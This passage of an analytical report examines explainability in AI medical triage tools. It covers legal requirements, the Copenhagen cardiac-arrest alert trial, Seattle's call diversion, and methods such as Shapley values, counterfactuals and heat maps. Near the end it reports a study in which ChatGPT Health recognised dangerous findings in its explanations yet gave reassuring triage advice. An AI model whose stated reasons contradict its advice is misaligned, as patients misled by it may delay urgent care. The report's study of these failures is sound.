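| US HTI-1 rule | Source attributes of predictive tools in certified records | None | January 2025; proposal to remove it in December 2025 | No separate rule |
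| Texas business code, chapter 552 | None | Notice by the date of service | 1 January 2026 | As soon as reasonably possible |
| Texas Senate Bill 1188 | None (practitioners must themselves review AI-generated records) | Notice of AI used for diagnostic purposes | September 2025 | No exception |
| UK defence AI principles and JSP 936 | Appropriate understanding, designed into the system | None | June 2022 and November 2024 | No separate rule |
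| NATO principles | Appropriately understandable and traceable AI | None | October 2021 | No separate rule |
| First Geneva Convention, Article 12 | None | Priority for urgent medical reasons only | 1950 | Applies in all circumstances |

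## Deciding what to explain, to whom and when

A buyer who has met every legal duty must still decide whether a triage tool should give operators reasons for every recommendation. The manufacturer could instead publish the tool's error rates, train the operators thoroughly and show them only a coloured dot. Doctors, philosophers and computer scientists have argued for years about which approach is better. The choice matters because reasons cost money to produce and take time to read, and a medic with thirty casualties has very little time.

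### The case for giving reasons

The most practical argument for showing operators a tool's reasons is that it helps them catch errors. Suppose a tool rates a man as minor because it measured 16 breaths a minute, while the medic can see that he is gasping. If the screen shows the breathing rate, she knows which measurement is wrong and can ignore the category. If it shows only a green dot, she has to decide whether to trust what she sees or a machine that may have better sensors. *Explainable artificial intelligence in emergency medicine* (Okada et al., 2023) adds that reasons can expose bias. If a patient's poor predicted outcome rests mainly on ethnicity or social status, a clinician has grounds to suspect the training data.

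Explaining an alert helps an operator catch the software's mistakes only if she has information about the casualty that the software lacks. A nurse at the bedside usually has it, but a medic looking at a map pin for someone behind a collapsed wall usually doesn't, so the reasons will seem plausible to her even when they are wrong. Explaining alerts also doesn't help casualties whom the software fails to flag, because there is no alert to explain.

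Another argument concerns responsibility. If a medic has to answer for a decision, as she does under the ATRACT checklist, it seems unfair to give her a verdict without the means to judge it. Casualties also have a claim to an explanation, because a person who waits longer on a computer's advice bears the consequences of its mistakes. Both arguments would hold even if explanations never prevented an error. The medic needs the reasons before she acts, while a casualty who wants to know why she waited can still use the answer the next day.

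### The case for accuracy first

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that demands for explanation in medicine are often misplaced. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they had good evidence that it did. On this view, a patient is better off with an accurate model whose workings people can't follow than with a less accurate one that can be explained.

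*Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026) sets out two replies. Christian Herzog holds that justified trust requires transparency and accountability as well as accuracy. Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want medical explanations to meet scientific standards by containing causal hypotheses that people can test and refute. That is probably too much to demand of triage, and START wouldn't meet that standard. A rescuer who tags someone red for breathing 34 times a minute has a reason but no hypothesis about the cause, and doesn't need one to decide who goes first.

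London's argument is weaker where it assumes that somebody has shown the tool to be accurate. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed 18 studies published since 2021. Eleven of them developed a model and tested it on past data, but none of the eleven tested it on independent data from elsewhere or checked its calibration, meaning whether its stated probabilities matched what happened. The NIGHTINGALE consortium found that there is hardly any real disaster data to test on. Measuring accuracy also requires a right answer to compare with. A register can show whether someone's heart had stopped, but experienced nurses can disagree about whether a patient belongs in triage level 2 or 3.

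Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam criticised explanations more directly in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argued that current techniques can describe how a model behaves in general but can't reassure anyone about an individual decision. A heat map, for example, shows which part of a picture influenced the model, but the viewer has to guess what the model found there. If the map highlights a soldier's thigh, the medic will probably assume the model detected the wound, though it may have responded to a dark patch on his trousers. The map might then make her trust the recommendation more. Ghassemi and her co-authors would rather rely on thorough validation and keep explanations mainly for developers looking for faults.

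In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejected the idea that developers must choose between an accurate model and one that people can understand. She argued that an explanation added afterwards can't match a black box in every case, because if it did, the explanation could replace the black box. Developers should therefore start with a model that people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a points score. She argued that such models often perform about as well as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful items like age, pulse and blood pressure.

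Emergency departments hold plenty of data like that, so a hospital should at least ask the vendor how much accuracy a points score would lose. Rudin's advice is harder to follow with sound and video, because no short list of rules connects millions of pixels to an injury. But a designer can split the task, so that black-box models measure the breathing rate by radar and detect whether the casualty obeys a command, and a fixed rule like START's turns these findings into a category. The reason for the category would then be exact, and the medic could check the findings one by one. Some findings might still be wrong, and the tool would also make START's mistakes.

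### The cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Corti's software for emergency calls is a good test case because researchers showed its alerts to working dispatchers at random and without any reasons. Region Hovedstaden, the authority for the Danish capital region, put the number of cardiac arrests there at about 1,300 a year. Neither the caller nor the dispatcher recognised about 230 of them. Recognition matters because a dispatcher who suspects an arrest can tell the caller to start chest compressions while the ambulance is on its way.

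During a call, the software recalculates the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from everything the caller and dispatcher have said so far. When the probability passes a fixed threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. The alert doesn't include the probability or the words that raised it.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The software processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847. For each of the 5,242 eligible calls, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. After the researchers removed false alarms and a few other kinds of call, such as those where someone had already started compressions, 654 confirmed arrests remained.

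| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert suppressed (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started instructions for resuscitation | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Yet the software was better than the dispatchers at finding arrests, detecting 85.0% across all the calls it processed, against their 77.5%. If the dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests.

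The tool outperformed people at detection but didn't measurably change what they did, which suggests that accuracy alone isn't enough. However, the trial was poorly suited to detecting a modest benefit. Blomberg and colleagues planned it around a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so following every alert could have added at most 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a range for the alerts' effect from about 2 points worse to 7 points better. The same dispatchers worked with and without alerts, and may have learned from the alerts what to listen for.

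Only 17.8% of the software's alerts concerned a real cardiac arrest, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. A dispatcher who has just had four false alarms might hesitate to act on the next alert, even with excellent reasons on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that acting on every alert would have added 1,519 ambulance dispatches, an increase of 2.7%. The increase is small because many of these patients got a full emergency response anyway.

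The trial therefore can't show whether reasons would have helped. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that no empirical study has investigated why the dispatchers made so little use of the alerts. The lack of reasons, the false alarms and too little training are all plausible causes. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have taught the dispatchers more about the tool and called for fewer false alarms.

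### Two futures for the same tool

*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of developing the Copenhagen tool further. It drew on four workshops with people from medicine, computer science and the social sciences. Two of the tool's initiators co-wrote the paper.

In one scenario, the tool stays a black box, and excellent results in clinical trials would be the only justification for using it. The developers would have to make sure that it works for every dialect and accent in Denmark, because a dispatcher couldn't tell when it had misread a caller. If it met speech that it couldn't process reliably, it should notify the dispatcher and make no prediction. But a trial can only succeed if dispatchers trust the tool, and they have no good grounds to trust it until a trial has succeeded. Amann and colleagues suggest a training module on how the tool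 works, what its error rates mean in practice and how to deal with its alerts.

In the other scenario, the screen highlights the words that contributed most to the alert. A dispatcher might see that a phrase she had dismissed matters, or that the alert rests on something trivial. The developers would have to check that the highlighted words drove the alert, which is harder when the vendor keeps the model secret. Dispatchers would need training with the highlights and a say in their design. Even then, the explanations wouldn't replace a clinical trial.

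Amann and colleagues also claim that software supports a dispatcher's decision only if it gives reasons. Without them, a dispatcher who disagrees with an alert can only obey or ignore it, so the software drives the decision. This is a bit overstated, because under the protocol they describe, the dispatcher is supposed to ask the caller again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. An unexplained alert can therefore produce new evidence, which may be more useful than a highlighted phrase. Their claim applies better to tools whose operators have nobody to ask.

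Highlighted words can also mislead. *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?* (2025) covers 375 calls that dispatchers had already treated as cardiac arrests. When the caller said the patient wasn't breathing, the patient was in arrest in 230 of 265 cases (87%). When the caller said the patient was breathing, the patient was still in arrest in 22 of 32 cases (69%). The percentages are probably much lower among ordinary calls, but a dispatcher who dismissed an alert because the caller had reported breathing could easily be wrong.

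### What has happened since the trial

Later studies have confirmed the software's accuracy, but they haven't settled whether it helps. Lee, Kim and Chang describe a 2023 analysis of its errors by Blomberg's group. The software detected 84.5% of arrests, and 17.1% of its alerts were correct, almost the same as in the trial. It tended to miss arrests when callers described misleading symptoms, reported normal breathing or had trouble with the language. Missed arrests produce no alert, so highlighting the words that triggered an alert wouldn't help with them.

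The same review includes one other randomised trial, in which Spangler and colleagues tested software that ranks patients by risk when ambulances are short. With the software, 68.3% of prioritisations were correct, against 62.5% without it. The result was better than the Copenhagen trial's, but the reviewers judged Spangler's trial to be at high risk of bias.

Seattle now uses Corti's software for a riskier task. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that since December 2023 the software has prompted dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance right away. Transfers rose by 32%. Michael Sayre, the fire department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the line more consistently, but they didn't. The department has no figures on whether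 callers do better or worse, and it didn't tell callers that AI was listening.

The rise in transfers doesn't prove that Seattle's dispatchers follow prompts more readily than Copenhagen's did, because nobody assigned the prompts at random. But a false prompt in Seattle can leave a sick person waiting for hours, whereas a false alert in Copenhagen sends unneeded help. Ryan Calo, a law professor whom Beekman interviewed, thinks a person wrongly routed out of the emergency system has a right to know how it happened.

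### Which recommendations need reasons

Amann and colleagues advise against a law that would make explanations compulsory for every tool, and the Copenhagen case bears them out. A tool can reasonably do without reasons for single recommendations if three things are true:

- Independent tests have shown that it is accurate in the setting where people will use it.
- The operator can quickly check the point in question.
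- A mistake leads to too much help, not too little.

An alert that prompts a dispatcher to ask "Is she breathing?" comes close to meeting all three conditions. If a tool fails any of them, the buyer should require it to give reasons for its recommendations. A disaster tool that assigns green and yellow pins fails at least the first and the last. Recommendations that lower someone's priority need reasons most, because it may be a long time before anyone looks at that person again.

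### What each person asks

Developers often explain the wrong thing. Okada and colleagues describe a tool that predicts when intensive care patients with a certain type of brain haemorrhage will get worse. Its developers showed how much each measurement had contributed to the prediction because they believed clinicians needed this to understand the model. In interviews, the clinicians said these numbers were of little help. They wanted to know whether the prediction made sense given the patient's physiology and everything else they knew about the case.

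It is therefore better to start from the questions people have and the last moment when an answer can still help them.

| Who asks | Question | When the answer is useful | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Where does the tool fail? | Before deployment | Error rates by setting and patient group; practice on cases it gets wrong |
| Operator | Why this category? | Within seconds | The two or three findings that led to it |
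| Operator | How sure is it? | Within seconds | A confidence level that matches past accuracy |
| Operator | What is missing? | Within seconds | A list of failed or outdated measurements |
| Operator | What would change it? | Within seconds, if the operator can check it | The finding that would move the casualty to another category |
| Casualty | Is a machine involved? | During triage if conscious, otherwise later | One spoken sentence |
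| Casualty | Who decides? | During triage | The role of the person in charge |
| Casualty | Can someone check it? | While the order can still change | How to ask for re-triage |
| Reviewer | What happened? | After the event | A timed record of the data, model version, recommendation and human action |

Designers most easily forget to explain what data is missing, and many screens show "not found" and "not measured" the same way. If a drone films a casualty only from the left and the software reports no bleeding, the medic needs to know that the drone did not film the casualty's right side.

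Uncertainty also needs careful explanation. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine* (2025), a review of 27 articles, warns that clinicians may depend too heavily on models that don't communicate uncertainty. The Copenhagen alert looked the same whether the probability had barely passed the threshold or was close to certainty.

It is worth showing operators what would change a recommendation only when they can act on it. A nurse who reads "Immediate, if her blood pressure is below 90" knows what to measure again, but can do nothing with "Immediate, if she were over 65", although it is just as true. A reviewer who suspects that the system treats an age group unfairly would want the explanation about age.

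Casualties ask simpler questions and need answers in everyday language. Mattioli and Pelillo write that physicians need enough causal detail to justify an intervention, whereas patients need an account that links their symptoms to causes they can understand. "Your breathing is good and the bleeding has stopped, so we're treating two others first" is better for a casualty than a risk score. It also lets her point out the mistake if the bleeding has started again.

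Someone has to plan the reviewer's explanation first, even though it is read last, because no one can recover data that the system never stored. One organisation's record may also stop when it hands a call to another. In Seattle, for example, an official told a council member that the ambulance contractor was responsible for tracking calls sent to the nurse line, because these calls "are now out of our system", according to FireRescue1, a trade site for fire crews. A reviewer who wanted to compare the software's prompts with what happened to the callers would need records from both organisations.

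### Turning transparency into levels

Nobody can test a phrase like "appropriately understandable" without deciding what it means. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the international engineering association IEEE, offers a way to do so. It defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for each of several groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The standard is for autonomous systems in a broad sense, which includes medical software as well as robots. For users, the levels are roughly these:

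1. Users get accessible documentation with the general principles of operation and example scenarios.
2. Users can rehearse with interactive training material.
3. Users can ask for a brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done.
4. Users can ask what the system would do in a given situation.
5. The system explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to the user's needs and circumstances.

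An assessor can check most of this by trying it out, for example by pressing "why?" on the tablet to see whether an explanation appears. A team can set target levels before development and assess the finished product against them. The standard doesn't specify which levels to choose. The highest isn't always the best, because Level 5 could show a medic too much text while she is trying to stop a haemorrhage.

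The levels leave two gaps in triage. A casualty isn't a user, and the requirements for bystanders suit people who happen to be near a machine better than people whose treatment depends on it. A tool can also reach level 3 with an explanation that no medic can read in time. A buyer has to add requirements to cover both gaps.

### A specification for a disaster tool

For a tool like RoboScout, in which a fixed rule sets the colour of each pin from the robots' findings, the buyer's specification might look like this. The numbers are illustrative, and the buyer should settle them with medics during exercises.

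| For whom and when | Requirement | IEEE 7001 | The tool passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, before deployment | A short guide and a rehearsal that includes wrong recommendations; separate rates of over-triage and under-triage by day, at night and for children | User levels 1 and 2 | New medics can name three situations in which they shouldn't rely on it |
| Operator, within seconds | Each pin shows the category, up to three findings that produced it, and the age of the data | User level 3, without a request | Medics can state the main reason after looking for three seconds, in nine cases out of ten |
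| Operator, within seconds | Missing findings appear as "not measured"; without breathing or response to commands, the pin is grey | Added by the buyer | A covered sensor always leads to a grey pin, never a green one |
| Operator, on request | The finding that would change the category | User level 4, in part | The category does change when testers enter that finding |
| Casualty, during triage | The robot announces that a computer is helping to set the order, that a medic decides, and that the casualty should call out if they get worse | Added by the buyer | Conscious role players can repeat who decides and what to do |
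| Casualty, after the event | A plain account of the software's part in their triage, on request | Added by the buyer | Former role players understand it without help |
| Reviewer, after the event | A timed record of measurements, model version, pins shown and medics' changes | A level for accident investigators, chosen with them | An outsider can reconstruct any pin from the record alone |

A grey pin means "go and look". Checking takes the medics' time, but without grey pins they could mistake a sensor failure for good health. The buyer should also forbid black pins. Whether a casualty is expectant depends partly on how many medics are free, which the robots don't measure, so the tool should report "no breathing detected" and leave the category to the medic.

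The specification doesn't include a confidence percentage, even though operators want to know how sure the tool is. A figure like 85% would mean something only if somebody had checked such figures against real casualties' outcomes, and almost nobody has that data for disasters. Until that data exists, the tablet could show whether two independent sensors agree on a finding. This is cruder, but the medic can understand it and the manufacturer can support it.

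## Producing an explanation of how and why a recommendation was made

A pin that shows a category and the findings behind it is easy to specify but sometimes hard to build. If a fixed rule sets the category, the software can list the findings the rule used. A neural network, a model with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that developers fit to examples, contains no such list. The developers have to compute the reasons separately, and those reasons may be wrong even when the category is right.

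The ATRACT checklist includes an explanation of how and why the system produced a recommendation. The "how" covers which sensors supplied the data, what kind of model combined them, and where the boundary between two categories lies. This is the same for every casualty, so the manufacturer can write it down once. The software has to work out the "why" each time, because it is specific to one casualty.

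An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output, whether or not it sounds right to a doctor. A doctor most needs a faithful explanation when the model is bad, and that explanation will often sound wrong.

### One casualty and one formula

An invented formula shows what each method can do. It isn't a clinical tool. It estimates how likely a casualty is to need a life-saving intervention, such as a tourniquet or a breathing tube:

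log-odds = −3.0 + 1.6 (breathing over 29) + 1.2 (heart rate over 120) + 1.8 (does not obey commands) + 0.9 (cannot walk)

Each bracket counts as 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it isn't. Log-odds express a probability on a scale where a model can add up evidence. Log-odds of 0 equal a probability of 50%, and the conversion is probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). The tool recommends "immediate" at 50% or more and "delayed" below that.

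Casualty A breathes 32 times a minute, has a heart rate of 124, obeys commands and cannot walk. Her log-odds are −3.0 + 1.6 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 0.7, or 67%, so the tool recommends "immediate". Small changes to her findings have these effects:

| Change to casualty A | Log-odds | Probability | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 67% | Immediate |
| Heart rate 118 instead of 124 | −0.5 | 38% | Delayed |
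| Breathing 28 instead of 32 | −0.9 | 29% | Delayed |
| Can walk | −0.2 | 45% | Delayed |
| Does not obey commands | 2.5 | 92% | Immediate |
| No heart rate reading | −0.5 or 0.7 | 38% or 67% | Undetermined |

Her category depends on the 50% threshold as well as on her findings. With a threshold of 30%, she would be immediate even at a heart rate of 118. Somebody chose the threshold by weighing the harm of missing a dying casualty against the harm of sending help to one who could wait. An explanation that lists only her findings leaves out that choice. *Time-Critical Reasoning* describes an early experimental system that made this kind of weighing explicit. The system, designed to help non-experts triage at a trauma scene, combined the probability of each hidden problem with an estimate of how much harm a delay in transport would do.

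The missing heart rate is a bigger problem, because the software has to put some value in the empty bracket. Casualty A comes out at 38% if it uses 0, and at 47% if it uses 0.3 because 30% of casualties have a fast pulse. She is "delayed" either way, and nothing on the screen shows the medic that a heart rate reading could make her "immediate". A truthful output would be "immediate if her heart rate is over 120, otherwise delayed". *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a critique of language models in medicine, argues that safe triage requires a system to "decline to close a case when key information is absent". The same requirement applies to a four-line formula.

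### Rules, point scores and curves

Under START, casualty A is immediate because she breathes more than 30 times a minute, and the rescuer stops checking there. Her pulse doesn't affect the result, so she would still get a red tag with a pulse of 118. START and the formula give her the same category for different reasons, and both explanations are faithful. But a medic who reads "breathing 32" doesn't learn whether she obeys commands, because the rescuer didn't have to check.

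A point score keeps most of the formula but uses whole numbers. Suppose fast breathing scores 5 points, a fast pulse 4, failure to obey commands 6 and inability to walk 3, and a casualty with 10 or more is categorised as immediate. Casualty A gets 12. This score gives the same category as the formula for all sixteen possible combinations of findings, and a medic can add it up without a computer. But it loses the probability, since 10 points and 18 points both lead to a red pin.

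Anyone who reads the score can also find its faults. A man who doesn't obey commands but has no other finding gets 6 points and is "delayed", whereas under START he would be "immediate". A man who breathes four times a minute gets no points for breathing, the same as someone who breathes normally. The explanation "Breathing not over 29: 0 points" would accurately describe how his breathing was scored, even though that score could lead to his being left to die.

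Additive models can fix the breathing problem by replacing each yes-or-no question with a curve and adding up the values. The curve for breathing could be high at 4 breaths a minute, low at 16 and high again at 32. A pulse that rose from 118 to 124 would add a little risk instead of a sudden 1.2. The developer can print the curves to show how the model works, and mark a casualty's position on each to show why she got her category.

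These curves describe the model exactly, but the model may have learned something false. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a well-known case in 2015. In records of pneumonia patients, those with asthma seemed less likely to die, because hospitals had treated them more intensively. A triage tool that learned this pattern would give asthmatics lower priority. A doctor can see in an additive model that asthma lowers the predicted risk and have the term removed, but the error might go unnoticed in a black box.

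A purely additive model can't represent how one finding changes the meaning of another. A pulse of 124 is less worrying in someone who has just run from a fire than in someone who has been lying still for ten minutes. Developers can add a term for each pair of findings that interact, but a model with thirty such terms isn't much easier to follow than a neural network.

### Bayesian networks and findings that nobody measured

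A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. When someone enters a finding, the software updates the probabilities of all the other variables. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* explains that the tables can come from data or from medical experts, and that the network still works when some values are missing.

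A network would estimate casualty A's missing heart rate. Suppose its tables imply that 60% of casualties with her other findings have a pulse over 120. The probability is then 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 38%, or 55%, and the recommendation is "immediate". Estimating is more sensible than filling in 0, but the recommendation now depends on a heart rate that nobody measured, so a faithful explanation has to mark it as an estimate.

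*Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales et al., 2025) describes how Team Chiron used this approach on real robots in the DARPA Triage Challenge. The team combined separate programs that checked for bleeding, breathing trouble, wounds and alertness. The engineers lacked disaster data, so they interviewed three experts in emergency medicine and turned their judgements into probabilities. "Almost always" became a probability between 0.8 and 0.95, and a casualty with a head wound was given a 0.7 probability of having closed eyes. Critics can look up and dispute any of these numbers, which they can't do with the weights of a neural network.

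The robots assessed 20 casualties, played by volunteers and mannequins, on nine findings each. That makes 180 fields to fill in:

| | Robot alone | Robot with network |
|---|---|---|
| Fields filled in | 55 | 171 |
| Right | 25 | 96 |
| Wrong | 30 | 75 |

The network almost quadrupled the number of correct findings but more than doubled the number of wrong ones, and only 56% of the filled fields were right. The team came fourth out of eleven in that round. The robot alone never reported on head injuries or movement. With the network, it reported on both for 19 casualties, and was right about the head for 15 of them but about movement for only 8. If a tablet shows all these findings in the same way, the medic can't tell which ones a camera detected and which the network inferred.

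The network also treated every label from the cameras as certain, because the separate programs that produced the labels didn't pass on confidence scores. If one of them mislabeled a red jacket as blood, the network would treat severe bleeding as certain and raise the probability of related injuries. The resulting explanation would accurately describe the network's reasoning but be wrong about the casualty. Rusiecki and colleagues suggest adding confidence scores in a later version.

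Even a transparent network needs some work before a doctor can follow its reasoning. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, developed a method for a network that predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, in the first ten minutes of hospital care. The software removes one finding at a time and measures how far the prediction moves. It lists the findings that move it most, and sorts them by whether they support or oppose the overall change. In their example, a patient has an 11% risk:

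- Raising the risk: at least 500 ml of fluids before hospital, a very low consciousness score, blood in the chest, and a high-energy injury
- Lowering the risk: a systolic blood pressure of 168, no long bone fracture, and a normal lactate level

A doctor who wants more detail can open a second level, which shows the hidden conditions that link the findings to the prediction. This patient had a 95% chance of a normal blood supply to the tissues, but a 49% chance of severe injuries. This is closer to a medical reason than a list of readings, because it separates damage to the body from failure of the circulation. A third level shows which findings affected each hidden condition.

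Readers could still misread the output, which describes the patient's risk as a "14% increase" over the average trauma patient, as a rise of 14 percentage points, when the risk rises from a little under 10% to 11%. Removing findings one at a time also understates the importance of those that duplicate each other. If two readings both point to shock, the prediction hardly changes when either one is removed, and both may drop off the list. Testing every group of findings would solve this, but the number of groups doubles with each additional finding.

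Kyrimi and colleagues asked 16 clinicians to name the important factors in ten cases. In 71% of the responses, the explanation included at least half of the factors that the clinician had named. The explanations were therefore plausible to clinicians, at least in these cases, all of which the model had predicted correctly. Their faithfulness to the model comes from the software computing the list of factors from the network itself, and the clinicians' agreement isn't evidence of that faithfulness.

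### Shapley values

The most common explanation for a black box's output is a feature attribution, which shows how much each input raised or lowered that output. Shapley values are a popular way to calculate it. They come from a 1953 game theory method for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members, and the SHAP software package made them widely available after 2017.

The calculation starts with no findings about the casualty, so the software uses an average mix of casualties instead. It then adds the findings one by one and records how much each changes the output. Since the change can depend on which findings were added earlier, the software repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each finding.

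In the invented formula, the order makes no difference to the log-odds, so the result is simple. Each share is the finding's weight multiplied by the difference between the casualty and the average. Suppose that in an ordinary group of casualties, 20% breathe fast, 30% have a fast pulse, 10% don't obey commands and 40% can't walk. Casualty A's breathing then gets 1.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.28. In a badly injured group, the frequencies might be 60%, 80%, 30% and 90%. The shares change a lot:

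| | Ordinary group | Badly injured group |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −1.78 | +0.27 |
| Breathing 32 | +1.28 | +0.64 |
| Heart rate 124 | +0.84 | +0.24 |
| Obeys commands | −0.18 | −0.54 |
| Cannot walk | +0.54 | +0.09 |
| Total log-odds | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The casualty, the formula and the recommendation are the same in both columns. But her pulse is the second most important finding when she is compared with the ordinary group, while her ability to obey commands is second when she is compared with the badly injured group. Both columns are correct because each shows how she differs from a particular group, and a screen that doesn't identify the group gives an incomplete explanation. A tool that compares disaster casualties with last year's hospital patients could rank the reasons in a way that makes no sense to the medic.

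Most people would rather read percentages than log-odds, but on the percentage scale a finding's contribution depends on the order in which the software adds the findings. If casualty A's fast pulse is the only finding, it raises her probability from 5% to 14%. If the software adds it after her breathing and inability to walk, it raises the probability from 38% to 67%. The Shapley value averages over the possible orders, so the figure on the screen may not match any change the medic could produce by correcting a reading.

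More complicated models cause two further problems. Twenty inputs have over a million combinations of known and unknown findings, so the software often uses only a sample of them, which can make the shares vary slightly from run to run. The software may also fill in the unknown findings independently of each other, which creates casualties who would almost never occur in reality, such as people who walk normally but can't respond to a simple command. The model's output for these unrealistic cases can be meaningless, but it is still included in the average.

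van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, point out that an attribution shows which feature mattered but not why it mattered. It doesn't show what would change the decision either. In the ordinary group, casualty A's inability to walk has the smallest of the three positive shares, yet she would be "delayed" without it.

### Counterfactual explanations

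A counterfactual explanation for casualty A is "with a heart rate of 120 or less, she would be delayed". The software finds it by changing an input and running the model again, which works even if the developers can't see inside the model. The statement is exactly true of the software as long as the developers run the real model. The EU Court of Justice has said that this kind of explanation may be enough for an automated decision.

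The main benefit for an operator is seeing how close the decision was. Casualty A's pulse is only four beats per minute above the limit, so a small sensor error could have determined her category. The attribution of +0.84 did not show this.

A recommendation usually has more than one counterfactual, and the designers have to choose which to show because the mathematics doesn't determine it. Casualty A would also be "delayed" if she breathed 28 times a minute or if she could walk. A screen that shows only the heart rate may lead the medic to think that the other findings don't matter. For triage, it seems best to show the finding that is most likely to be wrong and quickest to check.

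Someone also has to choose the alternative category. Van der Waa and colleagues note that the alternative is hard to infer from a question like "Why this decision?" unless there are only two options. With START's four categories, "why not delayed?" and "why not expectant?" need different explanations. The software can let the medic tap the category she expected, if she has time.

The most dangerous misreading is to take a counterfactual for medical advice, when it only describes how the formula's output depends on its inputs. For example, a drug that slowed casualty A's heart to 118 would change the recommendation without stopping any bleeding. A medic who understands this in a classroom might forget it at the roadside.

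### Heat maps and the ATRACT drone

Pictures need a different method, because a share for each of a million pixels would be useless. Grad-CAM, which ATRACT uses, produces a heat map in four steps:

1. The network processes the picture in layers. A late layer contains a set of coarse grids, each of which responds to some pattern in different parts of the picture.
2. For the category in question, the software calculates how much its score would rise if the values in each grid rose slightly.
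3. It gives each grid a weight based on that result, adds the grids together and discards the negative areas.
4. It stretches the sum over the original picture and colours the high values.

The viewer still has to guess what the network found in the coloured area, and the negative areas the software discarded may have held evidence against the category. If a camera had estimated casualty A's breathing, a map might highlight her chest, but it couldn't show her rate of 32 or the limit of 29.

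Ahmad and colleagues built a model that processes video and sensor data separately before combining them. For each soldier, the software cuts a clip from the drone's footage, and a small two-layer neural network turns it into 512 numbers. Another network turns the sensor readings into 128 numbers. A final layer uses both sets to classify what the soldier is doing as one of six actions: arm injury, head injury, limping, walking and collapsing, crawling, or running.

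Because the cadets' vital signs were healthy, the developers used intensive care records to alter the readings for three of the actions. They matched arm injury with patients who were bleeding, collapse with cardiac arrest, and head injury with brain injury. If the model's explanation for an arm injury included "heart rate typical of bleeding", it would partly reflect what the developers had assumed.

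The best accuracy was 85.7%, against 71.4% for video alone, but these figures probably come from very few test clips. Apart from 25.6% for heart rate alone, all the accuracies that Ahmad and colleagues report are multiples of one seventh (28.6%, 42.9%, 57.1%, 71.4% and 85.7%). This suggests a test set of seven clips, or a small multiple of seven, although they do not state this. With seven clips, the whole advantage of adding sensors would be one more clip classified correctly.

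The heat maps are more informative than the accuracy. For arm injuries, the map showed that the small network had responded partly to the background instead of the soldier. The same network misclassified arm injuries as walking and collapsing. A developer who saw that map would have good reason to collect more footage of arm injuries in different places. Ahmad and colleagues present the response to the background as a weakness that Grad-CAM exposed, which is a fair use of the method.

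The network classified head injuries correctly, and the map highlighted a hand raised to the head. Ahmad and colleagues count this as a meaningful cue, but it reflects how a cadet acts out a head injury. A soldier who is unconscious from a real one won't raise his hand. The map looks reassuring because a human viewer would also look at the hand, and it may well be faithful to how the network made its decision. The problem is that the network learned to rely on this cue from acted footage.

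The maps also cover only the video, so they would not show whether heart rate or posture readings determined the action class, or how an action such as limping leads to a low, mild or severe rating. A medic who got only the heat map would know part of the reason for the action class, but not how that class led to the rating she needs.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can explain casualty A's category in plain English: "She is breathing fast and her heart is racing, which suggests serious blood loss, so she needs help immediately." This is easier to read than any of the explanations above. However, nobody reported blood loss, and the model could have written the same sentence even if the category had been chosen at random.

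*TRIAGE* (2026), which despite its name describes a general model for predicting medical risk, shows how easily a language model can produce such reasons. To create training material, its developers had a language model write a rationale for each possible outcome of each patient, including outcomes that didn't happen, so that the finished model would set out both sides before making a prediction. Because a language model can write a rationale even for an outcome that didn't happen, a convincing rationale is no evidence that the prediction is right.

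The reasons an AI tool gives do not always match its advice. In January 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI, on 60 written cases in 16 versions each. The prompt asked for a short explanation and then a letter, from A for monitoring at home to D for going to the emergency department now. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) quotes an answer that identified early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, but gave C, for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Another answer described an asthma attack as "unstable" and in need of "prompt treatment", but also gave C. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the tool often recognised dangerous findings in its explanations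 yet reassured the patient.

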